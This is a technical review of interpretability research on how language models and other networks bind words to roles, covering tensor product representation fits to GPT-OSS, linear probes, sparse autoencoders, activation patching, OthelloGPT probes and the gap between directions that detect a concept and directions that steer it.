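Surprisingly, the formula often worked better than the activations it was supposed to imitate. The decoder reproduced 71% of the complex sentences from the real vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% from the formula's output, although it had trained only on the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have an imperfect tensor product structure, that the decoder learned to rely on this structure, and that the formula supplies a clean version of it.

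This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the real vectors contain enough information to recover 96% of the sentences. The formula uses the sentence itself, rather than the activation, to give each word in each position its typical contribution, so it restores words whose signal in a particular activation is too weak to decode. We also don't know that the imperfections are noise. They could carry information about how the words' meanings affect one another, which wouldn't help a decoder that only has to repeat the words.

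### Replacing the input to GPT-OSS

The decoder in these tests was a new network, so its success does not show that the language models themselves use the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in which the model itself had to produce the answers. It performed six tasks:

| Task | Example | Correct answer | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
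| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 | 185 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. | 1,772 |
| Code execution | Put "Q" in front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V | 3,771 |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. | 1,130 |
| Present tense | The economists stopped the polite tourists. | The economists stop the polite tourists. | 1,130 |
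| Question | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? | 1,283 |

The real code problems define two functions and two lists in Python, then apply one of the functions to one of the lists. Most of the real sentences are longer. GPT-OSS solved 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passives and more than 96% of the problems in each of the other tasks.

Each prompt began with instructions or worked examples shared by all problems of that kind. The researchers left the vectors for this part unchanged. They replaced every vector at all 25 layers from the first token that differed between problems up to the start of the model's answer, using a separately fitted formula for each layer. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer from the replacements.

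The best role scheme assumes that each token's vector encodes that token and all earlier ones. A role therefore combines the position of the encoded word with the position of the token whose vector contains it. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" has one role in the vector at "poet", which it describes, and a different role in the vector at "spy". With this scheme, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's original accuracy on every task. Schemes in which each vector encodes only its own token did worse, so the vectors evidently combine several filler–role pairs. For the three language tasks, roles based on counting from both ends worked nearly as well as syntactic roles.

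The largest gap was in arithmetic, but it was still small. A sum over filler–role pairs has no term that depends on two numbers jointly, so a linear readout can't recover their product from it. If GPT-OSS worked out −6 × 3 while reading the problem and then relied on the stored result, the replacement should have erased that result. Since the loss was small, it seems more likely that the model multiplies once it begins to answer, at tokens whose vectors the researchers did not replace.

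### Moving an adjective

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether individual role–filler pairs have the right effects, which replacing everything at once does not show. They used the editing technique from Soulos and colleagues' work on recurrent networks, subtracting the term for one pair from an activation and adding the term for another.

Suppose GPT-OSS has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense, and we want it to answer as if the economists were the polite ones. According to the formula, the vector h at "tourists" contains a term for "polite" whose role is "object adjective, in the vector of the object noun". We replace this role, r, with r′, "subject adjective, in the vector of the object noun":

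h′ = h − W vec(f rᵀ) + W vec(f r′ᵀ)

Here f is the filler vector for "polite". The vectors at "economists" and "stopped" need a different change because they contain no trace of "polite", since GPT-OSS computed them before reaching that word. In the sentence we want to imitate, "polite" comes before both words, so the formula requires an extra term at each token. The researchers made every change the formula required, at all affected tokens and layers. If the edit works, the model writes "The polite economists stop the tourists".

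Moving adjectives in this way worked 98% of the time. These are some of the other results:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Change a letter in a Python list | 99% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
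| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, with 100 trials each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. Most of the edits in the table did better than that, so the remaining types must average a little under 90%.

Changing only the vector at the edited word's own token worked almost as well as the full edit when the edit replaced one word or number with another, but was substantially less successful when it moved a word to a different role. GPT-OSS thus appears to keep a word's identity mostly at that word's token and to spread information about structure over many tokens.

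Perhaps these edits only change a word's place in the linear order. Two sentences help test this: "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, moving "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth makes it describe the librarian. In the first sentence, it moves from a phrase modifying the subject to the object. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase modifying the object. If only linear order mattered, an edit fitted to one sentence should work equally well on the other.

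The matching edit succeeded at least 94% of the time in every comparison. The other sentence's edit succeeded at most 7% of the time when the sentences contained prepositional phrases, but up to 61% of the time when they contained relative clauses. So the edits change syntactic roles, but GPT-OSS's encoding of these roles seems to be partly mixed with linear position.

### Pairs that the fit has never seen

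A good fit is not evidence that the vectors for pairs are products. McCoy and colleagues show this using two artificial encoders with random, frozen weights, one a tensor product representation and the other an atomic pair encoding. Decoders learned to copy lists from either encoder with more than 99% accuracy, and the formula fitted both encoders well.

To tell such encodings apart, the researchers withheld certain pairs from the fit. For example, they fitted the formula without any list that had C in third position, although the network had been trained on such lists. If the network's vectors for pairs share factors, the fit can estimate the vector for C from its other positions and the vector for third position from other letters, and then multiply them. If the encoding is atomic, the vector for C in third position is unrelated to anything in the fitting data.

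They then calculated the best accuracy an atomic encoding would allow. Suppose a test list contains n withheld pairs, and assume generously that the fit can still identify all the letters in the list. Once it has placed the familiar pairs, n letters remain for n positions. There are n! ways to arrange them and only one is right, so the accuracy is at most 1/n!. This is 50% for two withheld pairs, 17% for three and 4% for four. In the tests on artificial encoders, the formula generalised well to new pairs when the encoder used a tensor product representation, and failed completely when it used an atomic one.

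For some networks, the fit generalised only with an added penalty that pushes the filler and role vectors to use few dimensions. Without it, the formula is flexible enough to store a separate vector for every pair. In the three models that McCoy and colleagues used to set the penalty's strength, it raised accuracy for the vectors at full stops, with five pairs withheld, from 0% to between 86% and 90%, where chance is 1/5!, or less than 1%. The test remains valid because the penalty changes only the fit and cannot put regularities into the network's activations.

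With the penalty, the formula clearly beat the baseline for nearly all the letter networks, for the full stops of all seven language models (except at the first layer in some cases), and for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. The exceptions were the standard transformer that interleaved letters and GPT-OSS's arithmetic task. Arithmetic accuracy with two withheld pairs was only 43% on the pairs that the researchers used to tune the penalty, below the baseline of 50%, whereas the other five tasks scored between 94% and 100%. The reason may be that there are so few digits that, with three missing from each position, the fit had little data from which to learn how a position affects a new digit. Another possible reason is that GPT-OSS encodes numbers less systematically than words.

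Passing this test rules out a purely atomic encoding but not an additive one. The formula can reproduce an additive code if every filler vector f and every role vector r has an extra entry equal to 1, because the outer product of (f, 1) and (r, 1) contains f and r as well as their products. The standard transformer in the letter tasks could plausibly use an additive code, because each of its vectors has to hold only one letter, and adding a letter vector to a position vector would be enough for that.

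The networks that pack a whole list into one vector can't use an additive code, since they would lose the order of the letters. Their encodings must contain an interaction term, and the fit predicts it correctly for pairs it has never seen. This is the best evidence so far that trained networks bind with shared factors. The same argument applies to the vectors at full stops. It is weaker for GPT-OSS's six tasks, where the model can also tell where a word belongs from which token's vector contains it. (None of this guarantees that a network will handle pairs missing from its own training, since the researchers withheld pairs only from the fit.)

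### What the fits leave open

The researchers chose all the roles by hand, and the roles for GPT-OSS already encode some of the analysis each task requires. In arithmetic, a digit's role records whether a minus sign precedes it and which operators have appeared so far. In the language tasks, the role is the word's syntactic position, which is most of the information needed to turn a sentence into the passive. The formula therefore replaces GPT-OSS's processing of the input only with the help of a parser that the researchers wrote for each task.

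Such parsers are feasible because the inputs come from small grammars and fixed templates. The templates were even stricter for the tests with withheld pairs. For example, the tests on full stops used only lists of five nouns and sentences in which "and" joins two clauses of five words each. Nobody knows what the roles would be in a newspaper article or a long conversation. The method Soulos and colleagues developed to learn roles automatically might help, but they tested it on much smaller networks.

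A successful fit also does not show which roles the network itself uses. For example, a scheme that counts from both ends fits a network that counts only from the left. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues assumed the same pairs at every layer, although different layers probably encode different subsets of them. They accept this limitation because they wanted to find out whether any tensor product representation fits, and they left the search for the simplest one to later work.

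Finally, the formula describes the vectors but not the process that produces them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that GPT-OSS ever computes an outer product of a filler and a role. Despite these gaps, Zhang and McCoy adopt the general claim that neural networks represent structure as sums of filler–role products. They call this the "Tensor Product Representation hypothesis" and use it to explain several other interpretability methods.

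### Approximate symbols

McCoy and colleagues relate their results to the old dispute about symbols and neural networks. Eliminativists hold that theories of the mind can do without symbols, which at best roughly describe what a network computes. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy and colleagues reject both of these main positions and defend a third, limitivism, which holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. They leave open whether the limit involves more training, larger networks, less noise or something else.

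The idea is credited to Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which proposes that a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and that hard symbolic rules can describe the resulting competence at a higher level. The network's actual performance deviates from these rules because the network does not apply them.

The commentaries published with his article disagreed about whether this is a third position. The computer scientist David Touretzky classed it as eliminativist, because Smolensky denied that any symbolic theory could be exact. Touretzky's example is a thermostat that follows the rule "if it is too cold, turn on the furnace". When its switch closes, the contacts bounce for a few milliseconds and the furnace flickers. The rule does not explain the flicker, but nobody would abandon it for that reason. He argued that the important question is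 whether a network's deviations from symbolic rules are as trivial as the bouncing or shape the structure of language.

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick, by contrast, expected any formal model to match the brain only approximately, and saw no reason why an approximate match should not count as an implementation. This is also a good objection to McCoy and colleagues, because the voltages in a digital computer match its ones and zeros only approximately, and we still say that it implements a program.

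McCoy and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence for limitivism. The first is that the edits to GPT-OSS worked only 90.3% of the time. This is weak evidence, because some edits would also fail if the model implemented a symbol system exactly but used slightly different roles from the ones the researchers chose. The second is the rise from 71% to 96% when the formula replaced the vectors at full stops. This is better evidence because it suggests that the real vectors differ from the formula in ways that affect a decoder, although that decoder was not part of GPT-OSS.

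In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) take a rival view, arguing that symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the abstract problems that people and language models have to solve, while subsymbolic processes solve them. They point out that language models learn from data that symbolic systems generated, so symbol-like behaviour is not evidence for symbols inside the models. But they also call for research into how closely the models' internal workings resemble a symbol system. McCoy, an author of both papers, and his colleagues now argue that symbols matter in the internal processing as well as in the training data.

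The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026) defends a view closer to eliminativism. It argues that symbol systems are mainly external tools, like written equations and computer programs, and that both people and networks learn with effort to internalise approximations of them. Its main example is the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, a DeepMind system that reasoned in the formal language Lean reached the silver-medal standard, and a year later a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. This is evidence about how models search for proofs, but it does not settle what form their activations take. Limitivists also say that networks have something very close to an internalised approximation of a symbol system.

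The remaining disagreement is Touretzky's question about the thermostat. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the deviations are useful because they might let a network combine strict rules with the graded, statistical side of language. Their experiments could hardly have detected this, since a short conventional program could perform every task perfectly.

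## One binding formula behind analogies, probes and sparse features

If a network's activations have the form W vec(Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ) + b, standard interpretability tools should give predictable results, even though most of these tools use no assumptions about fillers and roles. Zhang and McCoy work out what the formula implies for vector analogies, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching. They then build a version of each tool from the fitted formula and compare it with the ordinary version.

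The experiments used simple inputs, so what the networks had to represent was known in advance. Recurrent networks copied or reversed sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. Larger models read sentences of the form "the ___ will ___ the ___", whose only roles are subject, verb and object. The subjects and objects come from the same 77 occupations, such as "linguist" and "chef", and there are five verbs, which gives 29,645 sentences.

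Three of the larger models were embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. On new sentences, the formula accounted for 90% to 94% of the variance in these vectors (an R² of 0.90 to 0.94). In three language models, the R² for the vector at the full stop was lower, at 0.74 for GPT-OSS, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because training does not explicitly optimise the full stop's vector to represent the sentence.

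Only three words vary in these sentences, and the fit had enough dimensions to give every word in every role its own vector. Unless the fitting procedure missed a better solution, the missing 26% to 36% must depend on two or three of the words jointly, and no sum over filler–role pairs can capture that joint dependence.

### Analogies as differences between bindings

Write ⟨2 1 7⟩ for the encoding of the sequence 2, 1, 7. If we replace the 1 in second position with a 5, the terms for 2 and 7 cancel, and so does b:

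⟨2 5 7⟩ − ⟨2 1 7⟩ = W vec((f₅ − f₁)r₂ᵀ)

Here f₅ and f₁ are the filler vectors for 5 and 1, and r₂ is the role vector for second position. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the other digits, so the same offset turns ⟨3 1 0⟩ into ⟨3 5 0⟩. Therefore ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = ⟨2 5 7⟩, which is the familiar word analogy applied to sequences.

In the recurrent networks, the encoding nearest to the left-hand side was the correct one 99.2% of the time. Zhang and McCoy kept the input sequences among the candidates, which avoids the flaw Linzen found in the tests on word vectors. When they computed the offset from the formula instead of from two other encodings, accuracy was equal or better for both sequences and sentences.

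They also compared the offsets themselves in ModernBERT, one of the embedding models. Offsets for the same change of subject in different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the formula's prediction. This is close to the best the formula could achieve, because the average of many equal-length vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to one another has a similarity of about √0.89, or 0.94, with each of them.

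However, the derivation doesn't depend on each pair's term being a product. With an atomic pair encoding, the offset would be v(5, second) − v(1, second), which is also the same in every sequence, so these analogies are not evidence for products.

### Probes as unbinding

A linear probe that identifies the token in position j should, according to the formula, do the same job as unbinding. Zhang and McCoy construct such a probe in three steps:

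1. Subtract b from the activation h and multiply by W⁺, an approximate inverse of W, to recover the filler–role table.
2. Multiply the table by the unbinding vector uⱼ to get the filler of role j.
3. Take the inner product of the result with every filler vector, and choose the token with the highest score.

Every step before the final choice is linear, so together they amount to one matrix and one constant:

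scores = F(uⱼᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺(h − b)

The rows of F are the filler vectors, and the matrix uⱼᵀ ⊗ I applies uⱼ to the flattened table.

Recovering the table is the difficult step. In the recurrent networks, the fitted table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries but the hidden state usually has only 256, so W has no true inverse. Recovery can still work because, with 20 possible tokens in each of six positions, the tables that occur vary in at most 6 × 19 = 114 dimensions. Zhang and McCoy use a pseudoinverse that damps the directions in which W preserves little information. They set the damping on sample activations and found the setting crucial, but they offer no principled explanation of why the recovery works as well as it does.

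The table compares some of the constructed probes with ordinary ones trained on labelled examples. GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks with gates.

| Network and task | What the probe identifies | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, reversing | First token | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| GRU, reversing | First token | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| GRU, reversing | Last token | 100.0% | 100.0% |
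| LSTM, reversing | First token | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| LSTM, copying | Fifth token | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| ModernBERT, sentences | Subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| EmbeddingGemma, sentences | Subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The constructed probes mostly do well and badly in the same cases as the trained ones. The GRU and the LSTM reverse every sequence correctly, and almost always still do so when the formula's output replaces their hidden state, so the information is present even where the probes score low. A trained probe can also score low when a better linear readout exists. For the first token in the reversing LSTM, the constructed probe, which is also linear, beats the trained one by ten percentage points.

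All the constructed probes for one network use the same matrix F and differ only in uⱼ. Zhang and McCoy conclude that probes for different positions may read the same filler vectors. The accuracies alone are weak evidence for this, because a fit with 64-entry vectors could also reproduce an atomic pair encoding.

The formula also predicts that some probes will fail on new words. Suppose a probe has to tell from the vector at the end of a sentence whether the doctor treated the nurse or the nurse treated the doctor. Swapping the two nouns changes this vector by

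W vec((f_doctor − f_nurse)(r_agent − r_patient)ᵀ)

up to sign. The direction that the probe must find depends on both nouns, so there is no reason for it to work on a driver and a passenger. In fact, the near-perfect probe accuracy that Dawlah and colleagues found, between 97.5% and 99%, holds only for pairs of nouns that the probe saw in training. On new pairs, a probe at the end of the sentence was right 28% of the time. They attribute the drop below the chance rate of 50% to the probing setup. Probes at the participant's own token, where a network can mark the role without also having to say whose role it is, reached 59% to 64% on new pairs. An atomic pair encoding would lead to the same failure at the end of the sentence, so this result too is evidence against a role-blind sum of words but not for products.

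### Sparse features as filler–role pairs

A sparse autoencoder computes the strength of each feature by taking the inner product of the activation with a direction, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero. If T is the filler–role table, the formula suggests one feature for each pair, with strength

fᵀ T uⱼ

for filler f in role j. Since T uⱼ is the vector of whatever fills role j, this is the inner product of that vector with f. In the earlier example with a = (1, 2) and b = (3, −1), the feature for "a in role 1" has strength 5 when a fills role 1 and strength 1 when b does. It therefore responds somewhat to similar fillers in the same role, but not to a in role 2. In activation space, the feature's direction is (W⁺)ᵀ vec(f uⱼᵀ).

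For the template sentences, this construction gives 77 features for subjects, 77 for objects and five for verbs. Zhang and McCoy compared the resulting autoencoder with two trained ones. The standard one is trained without labels and keeps only the k most active features for each input. The supervised one learns from labels to match each feature to a particular pair. "Quality" is the probability, averaged over features, that a feature is more active on a random sentence containing its pair than on a random sentence without it.

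| Model | R², standard | R², supervised | R², constructed | Quality, standard | Quality, supervised | Quality, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.929 | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.968 | 92.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.916 | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
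| OLMo-2-13B | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The constructed autoencoders come close to the trained ones, but neither measure is a strong test of binding. A feature that responds to "actor" in any role would score about 99.4% as a feature for "actor as subject". It fails only on the one in 77 sentences where "actor" is the object, and these count as ties rather than losses because it responds equally to both roles.

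For OLMo-2-13B, the constructed autoencoder reaches an R² of 0.98, although the formula behind it reaches only 0.64. The formula treats each pair as either present or absent, while the autoencoder computes a separate strength for each feature from the real activation, so it can reproduce variation that the formula misses. Its high score is evidence that these 159 directions cover most of the variation between sentences, but not that each activation is a sum of three fixed vectors.

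### Patching as a change of filler

Zhang and McCoy's patching experiment uses pairs of prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and the same text with "actor" in place of "linguist". The question is how far an activation from the first run moves the second run's answer from "actor" to "linguist". According to the formula, the two activations differ by

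W vec((f_linguist − f_actor) r_subjectᵀ)

so we can compute one from the other without running the model twice. Zhang and McCoy fitted a separate formula for each layer of three language models and repeated the experiment with these computed activations.

Each patch was scored at every layer and token position by how far it restored the answer. The scores for ordinary and computed patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher and differed by about 0.001 on average. Both kinds of patch worked at the subject's token in early layers and at the last token in later ones. The close match is impressive, but neither patch should have much effect at most other places, so the scores would easily agree there. The second sentence already mentions the student, so a model could also answer by choosing the other noun, without using the roles.

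Like the analogies, these patches would work equally well if the networks encoded each pair atomically. Zhang and McCoy therefore withheld some pairs from the fit, as McCoy and colleagues did. For the sequence tasks, they withheld one token from each position and tested the formula on sequences containing at least one withheld pair. Substitution accuracy averaged 94%, with 100% for the simple recurrent networks, about 95% for the LSTMs, and 82% and 91% for the two GRUs. An atomic encoding would have failed this test, so these networks must reuse something across positions.

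The test is easier than McCoy and colleagues' versions with several withheld pairs, because most of its sequences contain just one. If part of the encoding identifies the tokens regardless of position, the decoder could place the missing token by elimination. For the embedding models, Zhang and McCoy withheld seven occupations as subjects and seven others as objects, and the average R² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. But R² does not measure how well the formula predicts the interaction term, so it can stay high even if the formula captures only which nouns are present.

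### A factored probe for Othello

Zhang and McCoy fit the formula first and then derive probes from it. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) start from a model where linear probes already work and look for factors behind those probes. The model is OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. Given only a list of moves, such as D3, E3, it predicts which moves are legal next. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes can read the whole board from its activations if each square is labelled "current player's piece", "opponent's piece" or "empty". Lee and colleagues call these labels colours.

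With 64 squares and three colours, the ordinary probes use 192 separate directions in a 512-dimensional space. Nothing about them reflects the fact that the 192 pairs come from only 64 squares and three colours. Lee and colleagues replaced them with a single probe that has a vector r_s for each square s, a vector f_c for each colour c, and a linear map that turns the activation into a binding matrix B. The score for colour c on square s is

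r_sᵀ B f_c

This is the same as unbinding, with the square as the role and the colour as the filler. With 52-entry square vectors and two-entry colour vectors, the probe matched the ordinary probes at 99% accuracy, using 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because two directions per square are enough. Adding the same vector to all three directions for a square raises all three scores equally and leaves the prediction unchanged. Two directions per square make 128 directions and 65,536 parameters, and 56,582 is 86% of that. Two-entry colour vectors are enough for the same reason. One of their two main axes separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the players.

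The number of entries in the square vectors matters more. With 64 entries, the probe can give each square its own entry, and B then lists two readings per square. As Lee and colleagues point out, such a probe only reparameterizes the linear probes. They also built each square's role from a row vector and a column vector, but with eight entries in each, this version can also treat every square separately. With 52 entries, the squares have to share dimensions.

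Lee and colleagues tested whether the linear probes could fit into fewer dimensions without using squares and colours as factors. They used truncated singular value decomposition, which finds the closest approximation to a matrix for a given number of dimensions. At 80 dimensions, the approximated probes had as many parameters as the factored probe but were only 85% accurate. To reach 99%, they needed 120 dimensions and 50% more parameters than the factored probe. The comparison somewhat favours the factored probe, because it was trained directly for accuracy, whereas the decomposition only matches the existing probes as closely as possible.

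We can recover the linear probes from the factored probe by multiplying each r_s f_cᵀ back into activation space. When the square vectors have 64 entries, the resulting directions match the independently trained probes almost perfectly, and with 56 entries they are still very similar.

Lee and colleagues also edited OthelloGPT's representation of the board. To change the colour of a square from c to c′, they added r_s(f_c′ − f_c)ᵀ to the binding matrix, translated the change into activation space, and checked whether the model now predicted the moves legal on the altered board. On 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong moves fell to nearly zero, even when they changed several squares at once. But ordinary probe directions worked about as well, and the researchers tried many strengths for every edit, which makes it easier to find one that works.

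The most distinctive evidence is in the square vectors. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours by vector are also its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explain 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are.

Lee and colleagues compared this with two controls. In the first, they replaced OthelloGPT's activations with an artificial atomic encoding, which gives each square–colour pair its own random vector and adds up the 64 vectors for each board. The distances still explained 24% of the variance, presumably because neighbouring squares tend to have related colours in real games. In the second, every square had a random colour, and the distances explained 3%. Most of the board-like geometry therefore seems to come from OthelloGPT. But the factored probe also reached 99% accuracy on the atomic encoding, so high accuracy with few parameters does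 not show that a network's pair vectors share factors.

Lee and colleagues suggest that linear directions may be projections of more structured representations, which need not contradict the linear representation hypothesis. They do not claim that OthelloGPT natively computes tensor products or keeps separate subspaces for squares and colours.

### Echo features

Lee and colleagues also ask whether some of the features in sparse autoencoders are combinations of simpler components. Wattenberg and Viégas had analysed in 2024 what would go wrong in that case. Suppose a layer's activation is

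z = x + Ay

where x and y each contain a few out of m concepts, and A is a random orthogonal matrix that marks the second slot. If the concept vectors v₁, …, vₘ are nearly orthogonal, then Av₁, …, Avₘ are nearly orthogonal both to them and to one another. The activation z is therefore a sparse sum drawn from 2m vectors, and an autoencoder will probably list 2m features. The list does not reveal that v₅ and Av₅ are echoes of the same concept. Zhang and McCoy's constructed autoencoders have such echoes by design, since each occupation appears once as a subject and once as an object.

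*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a similar result for features that an autoencoder learned without labels. Each prompt mentions two people, and the model has to complete the sentence with the name of the one who receives something, the indirect object. For each of 16 names, at least one of the autoencoder's 1,024 features was much more active when that name was the indirect object than when it was the subject. We would expect this if each filler–role pair had its own feature. But the activations came from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the indirect object, so a feature for "Mary as indirect object" may just mean that the next word is "Mary".

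Wattenberg and Viégas propose a stricter test: looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many redundant features. The tensor product formula predicts such a transformation. The vector for filler f in role j is Aⱼf, where Aⱼ is the slot matrix for role j, so if A₁ is invertible, the matrix A₂A₁⁻¹ should turn every filler's vector for role 1 into its vector for role 2. The test needs either a very large number of features or some that the researcher withholds when fitting the matrix. In a 4,096-dimensional space, some matrix will turn any 77 linearly independent vectors into any other 77 vectors, even if the two sets are unrelated.

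### Pairs that a dictionary misses

With a fixed number of slots, the number of features grows in proportion to the number of slots. It grows much faster if a network multiplies two content vectors. Let x = Σ aᵢvᵢ and y = Σ bⱼvⱼ, and let a linear map π compress their outer product to the size of the layer. Then

π(xyᵀ) = Σ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ)

and the m original vectors have become m² potential features, one for each ordered pair. For 10,000 concepts, that is 100 million features.

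Wattenberg and Viégas see two problems with this. First, a person reading the dictionary would find many narrow versions of each concept. They cite a small language model's dictionary, which has separate features for prepositions in scientific contexts and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions. Second, most pairs are rare. If two concepts each occur independently in one of every 10,000 inputs, they occur together in one of every 100 million. In their example, "inspiring architecture", both concepts may be common enough for the autoencoder to learn, while the combination is not. They call such undiscovered features dark matter.

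*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. It focuses on how an autoencoder finds its features. The autoencoder applies one fixed linear layer and a simple nonlinearity to every input, and the paper contrasts this with searching for a sparse combination of dictionary vectors separately for each input. This explanation differs from one in which the dictionary lacks a feature for the pair, because a better search helps only if the dictionary already contains the right vectors.

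*PolySAE* (2026) changes the dictionary instead. Its example is a model reading the word "Starbucks". An ordinary autoencoder must either give the company its own feature or represent it by features for "star" and "coffee", which would look the same if the two words merely occurred together. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds terms for interactions between features when it reconstructs the activation. A pair of features can then contribute something beyond their separate effects without having its own dictionary entry. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that factoring pair features would also make existing dictionaries much easier to organise, if many of those features really are products.

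### Directions that predict but do not control

Echo features could also explain why the best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best one for steering. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy, and illustrate it with a hypothetical layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's vector:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

If v is the vector for toxic content, then Av in the new vector t′ᵢ means that the previous token was toxic. If we train a probe only on the last token of each prompt, which is usually a harmless function word, it will learn the direction Av, because v is rarely present there. The probe may predict toxicity well, but subtracting Av removes only the information that the previous token was toxic. The best intervention probably has the form −c₁v − c₂Av, with different weights c₁ and c₂ that we would have to find by experiment.

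Recent experiments confirm that detection and steering often favour different directions, but there are simpler explanations for this than echoes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The range runs from the difference between the average activations with and without the concept to a direction that corrects this difference for how activations vary within each group. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for detection was. The paper compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so the result does not come from steering more strongly in some directions than in others.

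The direction that best predicts a concept can differ from the direction that changes it. Let h = (c + n, n), where c is the strength of the concept and n is unrelated variation. The best probe is (1, −1), because its inner product with h is exactly c. But increasing c by 1 changes h by (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would also lower the second entry, which the network may use for something else. This example has only one slot and no echoes, so a difference between the two directions is not by itself evidence of binding.

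Other studies find the same gap with different methods. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth probe's whole direction from the activations changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 autoencoder features closest to the probe changed it on only 6.8%, while removing 16 features that were both close to the probe and influential on the output changed it on 12.1%.

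*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looked for directions that determine which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, such as a request for JSON and one for plain text. The direction that best separated the cases raised the main steering score only from 0.132 to 0.156. The average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, raised it to 0.530, and no single probe accounted for the gain. Wattenberg and Viégas would recommend combining several context-specific directions in this way, although the experiment does not show that the four probes are echoes of one concept.

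Dawlah and colleagues tried to steer the roles themselves. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing the activation along a fitted role direction made the model more or less likely to name a given participant as the agent, while a random direction of the same strength had almost no effect. But they found no sign that it changed which participant the model bound to the role any more than control directions did. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that swapping two participants requires a change that depends on both of them, which a single role direction for one participant does not supply. The edit may also have been too weak, since a separate check of the editing method failed in all three models.

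*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for echoes. It tested 50 concepts in four language models and found that later layers respond strongly to only a small set of directions. Restricting probes to these directions improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes therefore rely partly on information that has little influence on the output.

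Shafran and Geva also calculated which direction would best promote each concept in each context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. We would expect this if a concept has a different echo in each role. But a vector is nearly orthogonal both to its echo and to an unrelated vector, so low cosine similarity doesn't show which of the two we are looking at. To test for echoes, one would have to check whether the same matrix maps the best directions for many concepts from one context to another.

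## Binding across tokens: identifiers, pointers and pairwise tests

When several elements share one vector, the network needs an interaction term to record which element fills which role. A transformer can instead leave each element in its own token's vector. In "Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand", the two people and two countries can stay in four different vectors. The model then only has to mark which person goes with which country, and find Thailand when someone asks about Bob.

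### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models mark related tokens with a shared label, which they call a binding ID. On this account, the k-th person and the k-th country have the vectors

x = e + bₖ and y = a + b′ₖ

where e represents the person, a represents the country, and bₖ and b′ₖ are two matching vectors for label k. The labels don't depend on the content, so the first person gets b₀ whether she is Alice or Carol.

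Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B. They first replaced the activations for "France" with those for the first country in a different text. The model then placed Alice in the new country, so the activations for a country record which country it is and that it goes with the first person, but not that this person is Alice. Next, they swapped the apparent positions of the two people without changing the activations. This hardly affected the answers, so the model does not simply match people and countries by their positions in the text.

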